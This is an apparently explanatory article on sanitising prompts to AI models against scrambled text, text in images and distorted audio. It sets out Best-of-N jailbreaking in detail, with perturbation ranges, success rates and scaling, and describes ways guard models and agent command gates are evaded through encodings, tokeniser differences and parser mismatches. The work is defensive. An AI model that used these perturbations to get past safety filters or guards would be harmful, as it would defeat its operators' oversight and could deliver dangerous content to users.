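# Input sanitisation against scrambled text, typographic images and distorted audio in prompts to AI models

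## What input sanitisation is and how a model reads text, images and sound

Input sanitisation is any cleaning, checking or rewriting of what a user sends to an AI model before the model answers it. Companies that run AI services such as chatbots use it to keep out requests the model should not answer. The practice comes from web security, where programmers check what visitors type into a form before passing it to a database. The job is harder with AI models, because a user can misspell a request, put it in a picture or speak it, and the model may still follow it.

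A filter that blocks every message containing the word "recipe" will stop the harmless request "Please send me the recipe for onion soup". It will not stop "Plesae sned me the rceipe for oinon suop", a photograph of the original sentence in large letters sent with no typed message, or a recording of it at twice the normal speed with music in the background. A person would understand all three, and a current model may well too, but the filter only checks for the string "recipe". The scrambled version does not contain that string, and the picture and the recording contain numbers for colour and air pressure rather than characters.

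Such text is harder for people to read. *Reading without spaces* describes an experiment in which Rayner and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read sentences with transposed letters. Reading stayed fairly fluent, but the readers' eyes rested longer on words and went back more often. A popular internet meme wrongly credits Cambridge University with the claim that only the first and last letters matter, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*. Fast speech is also harder to understand. In *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023) report that listeners understood sentences played at 15.6 syllables per second better with 100 milliseconds of silence between the syllables.

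Models also lose some of the meaning of scrambled text, though usually not the gist. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a single typo in each of a tenth of the words in test questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 90.8% of the clean questions correctly, 85.8% when neighbouring letters were swapped, and 81.5% when a letter was replaced by one beside it on the keyboard. A plain request is probably easier to follow than these reasoning questions, where one garbled number can ruin the answer. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) conclude that a filter that only matches words is fragile.

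### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The dominant method is byte-pair encoding. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the method starts with single characters, counts how often neighbouring pairs occur in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words end up as one token and rarer words stay in pieces. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), "highest" becomes "high" and "est". The vocabulary of Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, has about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).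 The model turns each token's number into a vector, a long list of numbers whose values come from training, and its layers then process the vectors.

A word like "rceipe" is rarely in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser breaks it into several odd fragments. The meaning survives, probably because the model rebuilds the whole word internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models questions one character at a time and looked for whole words in the models' internal vectors. In Gemma-2-9B they recovered about 96% of the original tokens, and the model's accuracy fell by only 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points across four tests. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30 points on each. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the recovered words from the early layers, so the models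 do use the words they rebuild.

Models are limited in how well they can recover scrambled words. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scrambled long words and measured how closely the model's internal vector for each matched the vector for the original, where 1 is a perfect match. In the last layer, the match was nearly perfect when a quarter of the inner letters were disturbed, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. The surrounding sentence made little difference.

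However, defenders cannot assume that more distortion always makes text harder for a model to read. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find the lines missing from a document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst on half-broken text and partly recovered when every letter stood alone.

### How an image encoder reads pixels

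A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with numbers for red, green and blue. Most models that accept pictures follow the sequence described in *Hawkeye* (2026), a work on reading hard-to-read text in images. Software cuts the picture into small squares called patches, a separate neural network called an image encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small projector converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the results visual tokens.

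*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the older Gemma 3 divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so small print may blur while a headline stays legible. In Gemma 4, the operator can allow between 70 and 1,120 tokens per picture. The 12-billion-parameter version has no image encoder. It puts patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication, and the language model does the rest of the processing.

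None of these steps produces a string of characters. The letters in the photographed soup request affect the vectors in the same way as the edge of a table or a face would, and the model has learned in training which shapes go with which words. Models can learn this well. The largest Gemma 4 model, for example, scores 92.0 out of 100 on InfographicVQA, a test with questions about pictures full of text and charts. A filter on the message box can't check the words in a picture unless the operator adds a separate program that extracts them.

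### How an audio model reads a waveform

A recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. The older way to let a language model answer speech is to have a speech recogniser write a transcript and give the model only that. A text filter can then check the transcript before the model reads it. Many designers now avoid this because a transcript loses information they want. *TLive-Omni* (2026), a model for live shopping broadcasts, uses the sound itself to preserve the speaker's identity and the timing of speech against video.

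The designs differ in how they cut up the sound. TLive-Omni's audio encoder compresses speech to about 13 tokens a second. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that replaces every 600 measurements with one of 4,096 standard codes, at 40 codes a second, and reads the codes as if they were text. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter version does the least processing before the sound reaches the language model. It splits the sound into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 measurements each and projects them straight into the language model.

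Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, examined where speech sounds become recognisable in that model. They trained simple classifiers to identify the sound from the vectors at each layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers scored 0.04 at the input and 0.65 at the eleventh of 48 layers, so a filter at the input has hardly anything resembling language to inspect.

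Something like a transcript forms later, inside the model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found that the spoken words emerge in the internal vectors of speech models, and showed that the models depend on this text. Someone with access to the model's internals could perhaps inspect the text, but only after the input has passed any checks made before it reaches the model.

Noise hurts these models more than it hurts a good recogniser. In Billa's comparison, background voices as loud as the speaker cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy in judging whether a sentence was positive or negative from 90.4% to 80.2%, while a recogniser followed by a language model lost 2.6 points. This is encouraging for defenders, since a separate recogniser may catch words that the model itself picks up only partly, but the noise was ordinary babble, not chosen to defeat the recogniser. Changes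 of speed generally did less damage than noise in *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of four open models, although one of them lost 8.8 points on dialects when the speech was fast.

### Jailbreaks, guard models and two rates

Developers give their models further training, called safety training, to teach them to refuse certain requests. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4, for instance, rule out instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. An altered request can work as a jailbreak if the model understands it but does not refuse it as it would the plain version. Attackers can also send many randomly altered copies of one request until one succeeds, a method called Best-of-N.

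In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an image, and the model follows them. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C dates the term to 2022. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use it more broadly, for any attacker's text that a system treats as instructions, and call the hidden kind "indirect".

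Many services add a guard model, a separate model that labels an input or output as allowed or not allowed. Researchers need two measures to judge any of these defences, because a system that refuses every request blocks all attacks but is useless. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer under stated conditions. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses.

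*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using three automatic judges to assess the answers. It found that a model can have a low attack success rate because it failed to carry out the altered request, not because it was safer. A model too weak to read scrambled text will look well defended against it until its developer releases a version that can read it.

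### Four operations under one name

Validating means testing an input against a fixed rule and rejecting it if it breaks the rule. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a check that accepts only numbers from 0 to 10. It advises programmers to list what they will accept, because a list of what they will reject lets through anything they forgot to include. An AI service can validate the length of a recording or the type of an image file in this way, but such rules can't distinguish a recipe for soup from a recipe for something dangerous.

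Normalising converts different forms of the same input to one standard form, called the canonical form. In Unicode, which assigns each character a number, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on a screen. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) tells programmers to normalise such text before validating it. A filter then needs one entry for a word instead of several.

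Transforming with loss means rewriting the input in a way that permanently discards information. Hong and colleagues list paraphrasing as one such defence. A paraphrase would probably turn the scrambled soup request into clean English, but it would also ruin a request for help finding spelling mistakes.

The border between normalisation and lossy transformation is not sharp. Sperduti and Moreo put the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order, which gives all scrambled copies of a word the same form but also merges "form" with "from". In a vocabulary of about 1.09 million English words, only 1,372, or roughly 0.12%, merged with another. That share somewhat understates the loss in ordinary text, because the merged words include very common ones such as "from" and "there".

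Screening decides whether an input may pass, without changing it. A guard model that reads the soup request and labels it harmless is screening. Unlike a validation rule, a guard model has to judge meaning, so it can only screen what it can read. The gap that Yang and colleagues found between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B suggests that a small guard model may fail to understand a text that the larger model behind it understands.

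### Where the comparison with web security weakens

SQL injection is a classic web attack, named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting a visitor's surname between single quotation marks, the apostrophe in "O'Brien" ends the name too early, and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit the same flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C describes SQL injection as a recurring failure to handle data and instructions correctly.

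SQL injection can be reliably prevented because SQL has a grammar. The programmer sends the structure of the command first and the user's input, such as a surname, separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) notes that defences against SQL injection depend on this separation.

A request in ordinary language has no such grammar. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Gemma 4 has special tokens for formatting a conversation, but the model has only learned from examples to follow them, and nothing forces it to. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary". He advises developers to limit the damage that an injection can do, since they may never get rid of the weakness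 entirely.

The comparison is even weaker for jailbreaks, because the user's words are supposed to be instructions. Even a perfect separation of commands from data would let a harmful request through, since the problem is the request's meaning. CVE Find's *CWE-20 Detail*, which reproduces the general catalogue entry on input validation, states that validation is not always sufficient, especially for free-form text.

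Normalising transfers best from web programming to AI prompts, because web programmers also had to handle one string written in many forms. They could rely on the Unicode standard to define which characters count as equivalent, but no such standard exists for the scrambled word "rceipe", a sentence in a photograph or a fast voice over music.

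## What the checks must recognise: the range of altered inputs

Without a standard for such inputs, a defender has to start from the changes that attackers make. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Best-of-N method and gives a range for every change the researchers applied to text, images and speech. A defender can treat those ranges as a minimum specification, since anyone can look them up. They are only a minimum because the researchers did little to optimise their choice of changes and a real attacker can go outside the ranges.

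The ranges are less dated than the success rates. Hughes and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their percentages are little help in predicting how a 2026 model would do.

### The published ranges

Hughes and colleagues made three changes to text. In words of more than three letters, they shuffled the middle letters with probability 0.6, leaving the first and last in place. They changed the capitalisation of each character with probability 0.6. They moved each character one place up or down in ASCII, the numbering of basic English characters, with probability 0.06, so that "u" becomes "t" or "v". They kept this probability low because people soon stop understanding the request when more characters move. The soup request might come out as "PlsEae SEnd mE tHe rcEPie fOr oINon sovp".

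If the shuffle applies to each word separately, a filter that ignores capitals would still find "recipe" in about 29% of such copies. That doesn't help much against an attacker who sends hundreds of copies and needs only one to get through.

For images, the researchers drew the request, correctly spelt, over a black background scattered with 50 to 80 coloured blocks. The image's height and width each varied from 240 to 600 pixels. The text could be any colour and start anywhere in the upper left quarter of the image, and the largest lettering was ten times the size of the smallest. The researchers chose the text colour without regard to the blocks, so parts of some requests were probably close to invisible. The typed message only told the model to follow the instructions in the image.

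They also list 104 fonts, which probably overstates the variety. They counted the font numbers that worked in OpenCV, a programming library for images. Its classic drawing function has only eight basic typefaces, which means many of the numbers must produce the same letters. A defender who tests an image check should add ordinary printed fonts and handwriting.

Speech was altered in six ways. The speed ranged from a third of normal to triple, the pitch shifted by up to 20 semitones either way, and the volume changed by a factor of up to 1,000 either way. The other three changes added background noise, background music or a second voice, each at a signal-to-noise ratio between -10 and 30 decibels. This ratio is the power of the request relative to that of the background, and each increase of 10 decibels multiplies it by ten.

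The paper is inconsistent about which end of that scale is noisier. One appendix describes the noise as inaudible at -10 decibels and dominant at 30, while another treats low values as noisy, which is the usual convention. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a work on making audio models more robust, also follows that convention, treating noise at -20 decibels as so heavy that a correct answer becomes highly unlikely. Under this convention, the noisiest recordings in the Best-of-N range have a background ten times as powerful as the speech.

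Most of the recordings were altered much less than these limits allow. The researchers drew each value from a bell curve centred on the middle of its range, so about two thirds of the copies played at 0.77 to 1.3 times normal speed, and about two thirds had their pitch shifted by five semitones or less. A check that rejects only extreme recordings would let most of them through.

### How often the altered requests worked

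Hughes and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and sent altered copies of each until one succeeded or they reached a limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had flagged. They counted a partial answer as a success if it gave relevant information. They also switched off Google's optional safety filter for Gemini.

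Their success rates therefore measure coverage at N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Per-attempt success, the share of individual altered copies that succeed, can be tiny even when coverage is high.

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
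| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single unaltered text request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Image requests succeeded less often than text requests on every model, while speech requests succeeded more often than text requests on both Gemini models. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the text requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts.

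The attack also worked on models with extra protection. It succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breakers, which are meant to interrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. When Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) published the study at the NeurIPS conference, they added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the defences they had bypassed. In the online discussion *best of n jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported a 69.2% success rate against the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, with a trajectory similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

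Part of this success comes from repetition alone. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request on the first try and answer it on the hundredth. To measure this effect separately, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unaltered. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered text succeeded on about 24% of requests, 3.5 times the share for plain text. The gain was also 3.5 times on either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 times on the other, but it is unclear which gain belongs to which model because the researchers seem to have swapped the two models' success rates in that passage. With images, plain white text on black never got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Altered speech succeeded 3 times as often as plain speech on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

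An operator can remove most of the randomness in a model's responses by setting its temperature to zero. This made repeating plain text almost useless, but it did much less against altered text. Coverage with altered text fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between.

Newer models resist fixed disguises far better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six, including encodings, simple ciphers and role-play, on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. By this measure, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). When an attacking model rewrote the request in response to refusals, the best method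 reached success rates of 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Cleaning up the form of an input does not stop these attacks, because they change the wording itself.

Best-of-N may still work despite those low figures, because Franco applied each disguise to each request only once rather than sending thousands of random copies. If every attempt on every request had an independent 0.17% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed on about 82% of requests. The true figure would probably be much lower, because successes tend to concentrate on the easier requests, but it could still be far above 0.17%. Older models remain exposed. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, repeated the published text changes on three undefended models that anyone can download, 89%, 92% and 62% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts.

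### The power law

Coverage rises quickly at first and then slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, which is the same as coverage at N. The left side is large when few requests have succeeded and reaches zero when all have. The number a reflects how well the model resists at the start, and b reflects how fast that resistance falls with more attempts. Plotting the left side against N on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope −b.

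For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, coverage was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log(0.41) is 0.89 and −log(0.78) is 0.25, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divided −log(coverage) by about 3.6. That gives b = log(3.6)/log(100), or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase multiplies −log(coverage) by about 0.53, so at 1,000 attempts it should be 0.89 × 0.53 = 0.47, which corresponds to coverage of about 62%. The researchers observed 62.7%. This is only an illustration, since a line through two points doesn't show how well the law fits elsewhere. In their own test, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final coverage with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across models and input types.

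Lowering b helps a defender more than raising a, because the advantage grows with every further attempt. With b at 0.28, a defence that doubled a and left b alone would force the attacker to make about twelve times as many attempts for the same coverage. That is a real obstacle, but an automated attacker may be able to overcome it. At the prices of the time, 100 attempts on each of the 159 requests cost about $9 in total on GPT-4o, including the grading. In the same online discussion, one of the researchers expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but had not yet tested this.

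The curve is a power law because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the share that had not succeeded after N attempts would be (1−p)^N, which shrinks much faster. Instead, the easy requests succeed within a few attempts, and after that the curve depends on the hard ones that remain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived this by assuming that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share that has not succeeded is then proportional to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero.

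This is a power law in 1 − ASR, whereas Hughes and colleagues used −log(ASR). The two are nearly equal when coverage is close to 100%. On the Claude figures, Feng and colleagues' formula would predict 64% at 1,000 attempts instead of 62%. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict coverage at 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

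They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Random alterations did worse than a rival method on a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but did better by the fifteenth. A defender who tests each disguise only once could therefore rank the threats in the wrong order.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent slowly rises with N. A straight line fitted to a short test would then underestimate what a patient attacker can achieve. Hughes and colleagues saw this underestimation on the models with the highest final coverage, though they blamed it partly on their own method, which assumed that any request that had not yet succeeded never would. Biroli tested only five small open models, and mostly added noise to their internal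 vectors instead of changing characters, so the question remains open for large commercial systems. For now, a defender can reasonably use the power law to decide how long a test should be, but not as an upper limit on coverage.

### Successful inputs rarely work twice

Blocking only the inputs that have already succeeded would probably give limited protection, because the same input often fails when sent again. Hughes and colleagues resent successful inputs unchanged and got a harmful answer, on average, only about 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most recordings were less reliable than the audio average suggests, with a median success rate of about 2% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

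No particular setting accounted for the successes either. The researchers applied 480 combinations of audio changes to every request, and none succeeded on more than 4% of requests. A single audio change, such as faster speech alone, raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Success also depended heavily on small differences. Speeding a recording up by 10% before applying a combination that had worked cut its success rate to about a tenth.

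The researchers looked for a pattern that would separate successes from failures and found nothing a filter could use. Models given lists of successful and unsuccessful text prompts identified no difference between them. For audio, the researchers found no link between the changes that worked and the topic of the request. They also trained classifiers to predict success from the settings and an encoding of the original recording. A classifier that used both scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best one, which left out the encoding, scored 0.68. These scores may reflect a faint signal, but a filter built on it would block a great many harmless recordings.

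A blocklist of known bad inputs would therefore rarely find a match. Shuffling and capitals alone can turn the eight-word soup request into more than 100 trillion different strings, even without changing any character to a neighbouring one. An attacker has no reason to reuse an old string, which would probably fail anyway. Recordings are even harder to match. When the researchers applied the same settings to the same file again, the result sounded identical, but more than half of its measurements had changed slightly, so an exact digital fingerprint would no longer match.

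### Which changes can be undone

A list is more useful if the defender can first reduce many altered copies to one canonical form. How well that works depends on the change. Some changes are exactly reversible, meaning a fixed rule recovers the wording without guessing. Others are only approximately reversible, because software has to guess and will sometimes be wrong. A change is irreversible if the altered input no longer contains enough information to separate the request from what was added.

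Misspellings show why the middle category matters. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), a benchmark for turning informal spelling into standard spelling, analyses the mistakes language models make at this task. The most common was replacing a word with the wrong one, followed by changing a word that needed no correction. Either mistake could turn a harmless request into a suspicious one, or the reverse.

Extreme volume changes destroy information in audio, so they can't be fully undone. A common format stores each measurement of the sound as a whole number between -32,768 and 32,767. Turning the volume down by a factor of 1,000 shrinks the loudest possible sound to about 33, and rounding removes most of the detail in quiet speech. Turning it up by the same factor pushes nearly every measurement to one end of that range.

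An irreversible change can still leave the words recognisable. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that adding noise at 10 decibels has little effect on the overall number of errors speech recognisers make. On the usual convention, 10 decibels is the middle of the Best-of-N range, so a recogniser may transcribe many of the noisy copies well even though it can't restore the original sound. Music and a second voice could be harder to handle than the steady noise in that test.

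The ratings below concern the wording of the request and consider each change separately. Hughes and colleagues applied several changes at once, and a combination is at least as hard to undo as its hardest part.

| Input | Change | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Random capitals | Exactly reversible | Lower-casing every letter gives one form, although "US" and "us" become the same. |
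| Text | Shuffled middle letters | Approximately reversible | A dictionary usually identifies the word, but "form" and "from" contain the same letters. |
| Text | Characters moved by one code | Approximately reversible | A "t" may be correct or may stand for "s" or "u", and only the context can decide. |
| Image | Height and width | Exactly reversible | Padding every picture to a common size leaves the letters untouched. |
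| Image | Position of the text | Exactly reversible | Moving the whole text does not alter any letter. |
| Image | Coloured blocks | Approximately reversible | Software has to separate the letters from the shapes behind them. |
| Image | Font | Approximately reversible | Text recognition removes differences of style but misreads some letters. |
| Image | Scale and thickness of the text | Approximately reversible | Enlarging small letters helps but cannot add detail that the picture lacks. |
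| Image | Colour of the text | Approximately reversible | Raising the contrast works unless a letter has the same colour as the block behind it. |
| Audio | Speed | Approximately reversible | Software has to guess the original speed, and fast copies may have lost high frequencies. |
| Audio | Pitch | Approximately reversible | Voices differ naturally in pitch, so the original is uncertain, and shifting it back adds distortion. |
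| Audio | Volume | Approximately reversible | Rescaling works until loud sounds hit the ceiling or quiet ones round away. |
| Audio | Background noise | Irreversible | Filters can weaken the noise but cannot recover the exact speech underneath. |
| Audio | Background music | Irreversible | Music shares many frequencies with speech, so removing it also damages the voice. |
| Audio | Background speech | Irreversible | The voices overlap, and software also has to decide which one is making the request. |

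## Putting the checks in the right order

Restoring an altered request to its plain wording does no good if the filter has already approved the altered version. For text, a sensible order of steps is:

1. Reject input that is too long or in a format the service does not accept.
2. Decode containers, meaning encodings that wrap a whole text in other characters. A common one is Base64, which writes any data with 64 ordinary letters, digits and symbols.
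3. Normalise the decoded text.
4. Compare the cleaned text with the raw input to see how much changed.
5. Screen the cleaned text, and preferably the raw text as well, with word filters and a guard model.
6. Pass the cleaned text on to the model.
7. Log the decision and everything the earlier steps removed or changed.

For "Plesae sned me the rceipe for oinon suop", the second step finds nothing to decode, the third restores the spelling, and the fourth reports that five of the eight words changed. The guard model and the answering model then both receive "Please send me the recipe for onion soup". For pictures and recordings, software first extracts the words, and the same steps follow in the same order.

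*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes CASCADE, a system for checking text on its way to models that use outside tools. Its rule engine normalises characters, decodes seven encodings and produces four versions of each input: the original, the normalised text, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lower case. It then tests all four against 93 patterns, so a phrase that appears in only one version still counts as a match.

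### Why checking before normalising fails

Web programmers have long known this mistake. *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it "Validate Before Canonicalize". Its example is a program that should only open files in one folder. The program checks that the path starts with "/safe_dir/" and then converts the path to its simplest form. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but ".." means "go up one level", so the simplified path is "/", the top of the disk. The programmer can fix this by swapping the two steps.

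MITRE lists a closely related error, in which a program checks the input before filtering out unwanted characters. Removing characters from the middle of a string can join the pieces on either side into a word the check would have blocked.

Cleaning an AI prompt after filtering it can be worse than not cleaning it at all. If the cleaning step corrects "rceipe" after the word filter has approved it, the model receives a clear request instead of a garbled one.

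The same error turns up in current software. In one test from *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026), a guard searched the raw text of an AI agent's command for a blocked word. Part of the word was written in escape codes, which stand for ordinary characters, so the guard missed it and approved the command. The next program decoded the word and ran the command.

Guard models need normalised text too, even though they classify text by its meaning. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, 100 harmful requests in various encodings. Neither blocked more than 2 in 100 of the requests written in a genuine cipher. When invisible characters separated the letters, the guards' internal vectors showed signs that they had detected harmful content in some of the requests they approved. These made up 8 in 100 requests on one guard and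 7 in 100 on the other. Cleaning the text first should help in both cases, because the guard then classifies plain language like the text it was trained on.

*ToolRosetta* (2026) rewrote agents' actions as program code instead of the usual format, which shifted the verdicts of four specialised guards by 21 to 47 percentage points. A forty-line program that restored the usual format before the guards read the actions removed the shift completely. It worked so well because the rewriting was exactly reversible. Misspellings can be reversed only approximately, so correcting them before the guard reads a request would probably help less.

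### When the checker and the model read different text

Even a well-ordered pipeline fails if the model receives a different input from the one the filter checked. The easiest way to make this mistake is to have the filter clean and approve a copy of the prompt, then forward the original. Programmers may well prefer this because it preserves the user's wording.

*ParseGap* (2026) describes the same design in coding agents, which write and run commands on a computer. A gate splits the command into parts, checks them, and then sends the original string to the shell, the program that runs it. If the gate and the shell interpret the string differently, the command that runs is not the one the gate approved. Such differences are common. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* compared 55 pairs of parsers (programs that split structured text into parts) in actual use and found that 43 pairs interpreted at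 least one input differently. Most of these differences are harmless, because an attacker benefits only when a gate's decision depends on the part that is interpreted differently.

Passing on only the cleaned version closes this gap. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) tested five guard models that judge an agent's actions from fields such as the destination of a file. Text added to a field fooled them in 20.1% to 66.2% of attempts, depending on the model. When the guards received only the value extracted from the field, the rate fell to zero for all five. Even then, destinations with misleading names fooled the guards in 20.3% to 50.0% of attempts. A fixed rule applied to the same values made no errors, so a defender who can reduce an input to a simple value may not need a model to judge it.

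The mismatch can also occur in reverse. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, describes a defence that replaces each instruction with the closest command on a fixed list. In that setup, a filter checks the raw instruction, but the robot carries out the replacement, which may be the wrong command.

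A checker may also receive less of the prompt than the model does. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates foreign-language prompts into English and cuts every text to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. If the model behind such a checker receives the whole message, the rest goes unchecked. The operator should either split long messages into overlapping pieces and screen each one, or reject messages that exceed the checker's limit.

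Two models can read the same string differently because their tokenisers split it in different places. HiddenLayer's *The TokenBreak Attack* reports that slightly altered words, which the target model still understood, misled guards that used byte-pair or WordPiece tokenisers but not guards that used Unigram tokenisers. Normalising the text for both models should reduce this problem, since tokenisers usually keep common words whole when they are in standard spelling.

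The tokeniser can also undo a filter's work. A user who types out one of the markers that format a conversation may produce the reserved token. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) altered these markers in 16,415 ways, including changes of case and extra spaces, and 27.3% of the results still produced a reserved token. Filters that searched for the markers by name stopped all of them, but also interfered with some legitimate content, such as a programmer's question about the markers. It is safer to run this check on the list of token numbers, since that is what the model receives.

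A guard with access to the same content as the model can still misclassify it. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), transcribing the text in images for WildGuard raised the share of attacks it blocked from 9% to 92%, but also raised the share of harmless inputs it blocked from 0% to 69%.

Sometimes the model needs the raw text, as when a user asks for help with spelling mistakes or a broken web address. The pipeline can then screen both the raw and cleaned versions and pass on the raw one. The model must receive only text that the checker has screened.

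### Comparing the raw and cleaned versions

Comparing the raw text with the cleaned text takes little compute and gives the defender information that neither version provides alone. The simplest measure is the share of words that changed, which is 63% for the scrambled soup request. The number of changed words is also useful, because a single typo changes 12.5% of an eight-word message. Other useful signs are how many layers were decoded and how many invisible characters were removed. The operator can also run the guard on both versions. If it approves the raw text but blocks the cleaned text, the disguise would probably have worked without the cleaning.

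A large difference between the original and cleaned text is weak evidence of bad intent, because cleaning can also greatly change names, program code and sentences in a language the cleaner does not support. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the service's ordinary traffic.

A small difference before and after cleaning is also weak evidence that a text is harmless, because the comparison only detects what the cleaner can change. Text in a cipher the cleaner doesn't support passes through unchanged and scores zero. *Broken-Token* (2025) measures the average number of characters per token, which is unusually low in disguised text. This helps here because it needs only the raw text. Unusual but harmless text could also score low, so this measure, too, works better as a warning than as a reason to reject.

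### Decoding until nothing changes

One round of decoding may leave another encoding underneath. Suppose a message contains this string:

`b25pb24gc291cA%3D%3D`

A website could produce it innocently by putting Base64 text into a web address. Base64 often ends in equals signs, which have a special meaning in web addresses, so the site writes each one as "%3D". This is called URL encoding or percent-encoding. A decoder that tries every method it knows, over and over, proceeds as follows:

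| Round | What the decoder does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes the URL encoding | `b25pb24gc291cA==` |
| 2 | Decodes the Base64 | onion soup |
| 3 | Finds nothing to change | onion soup |

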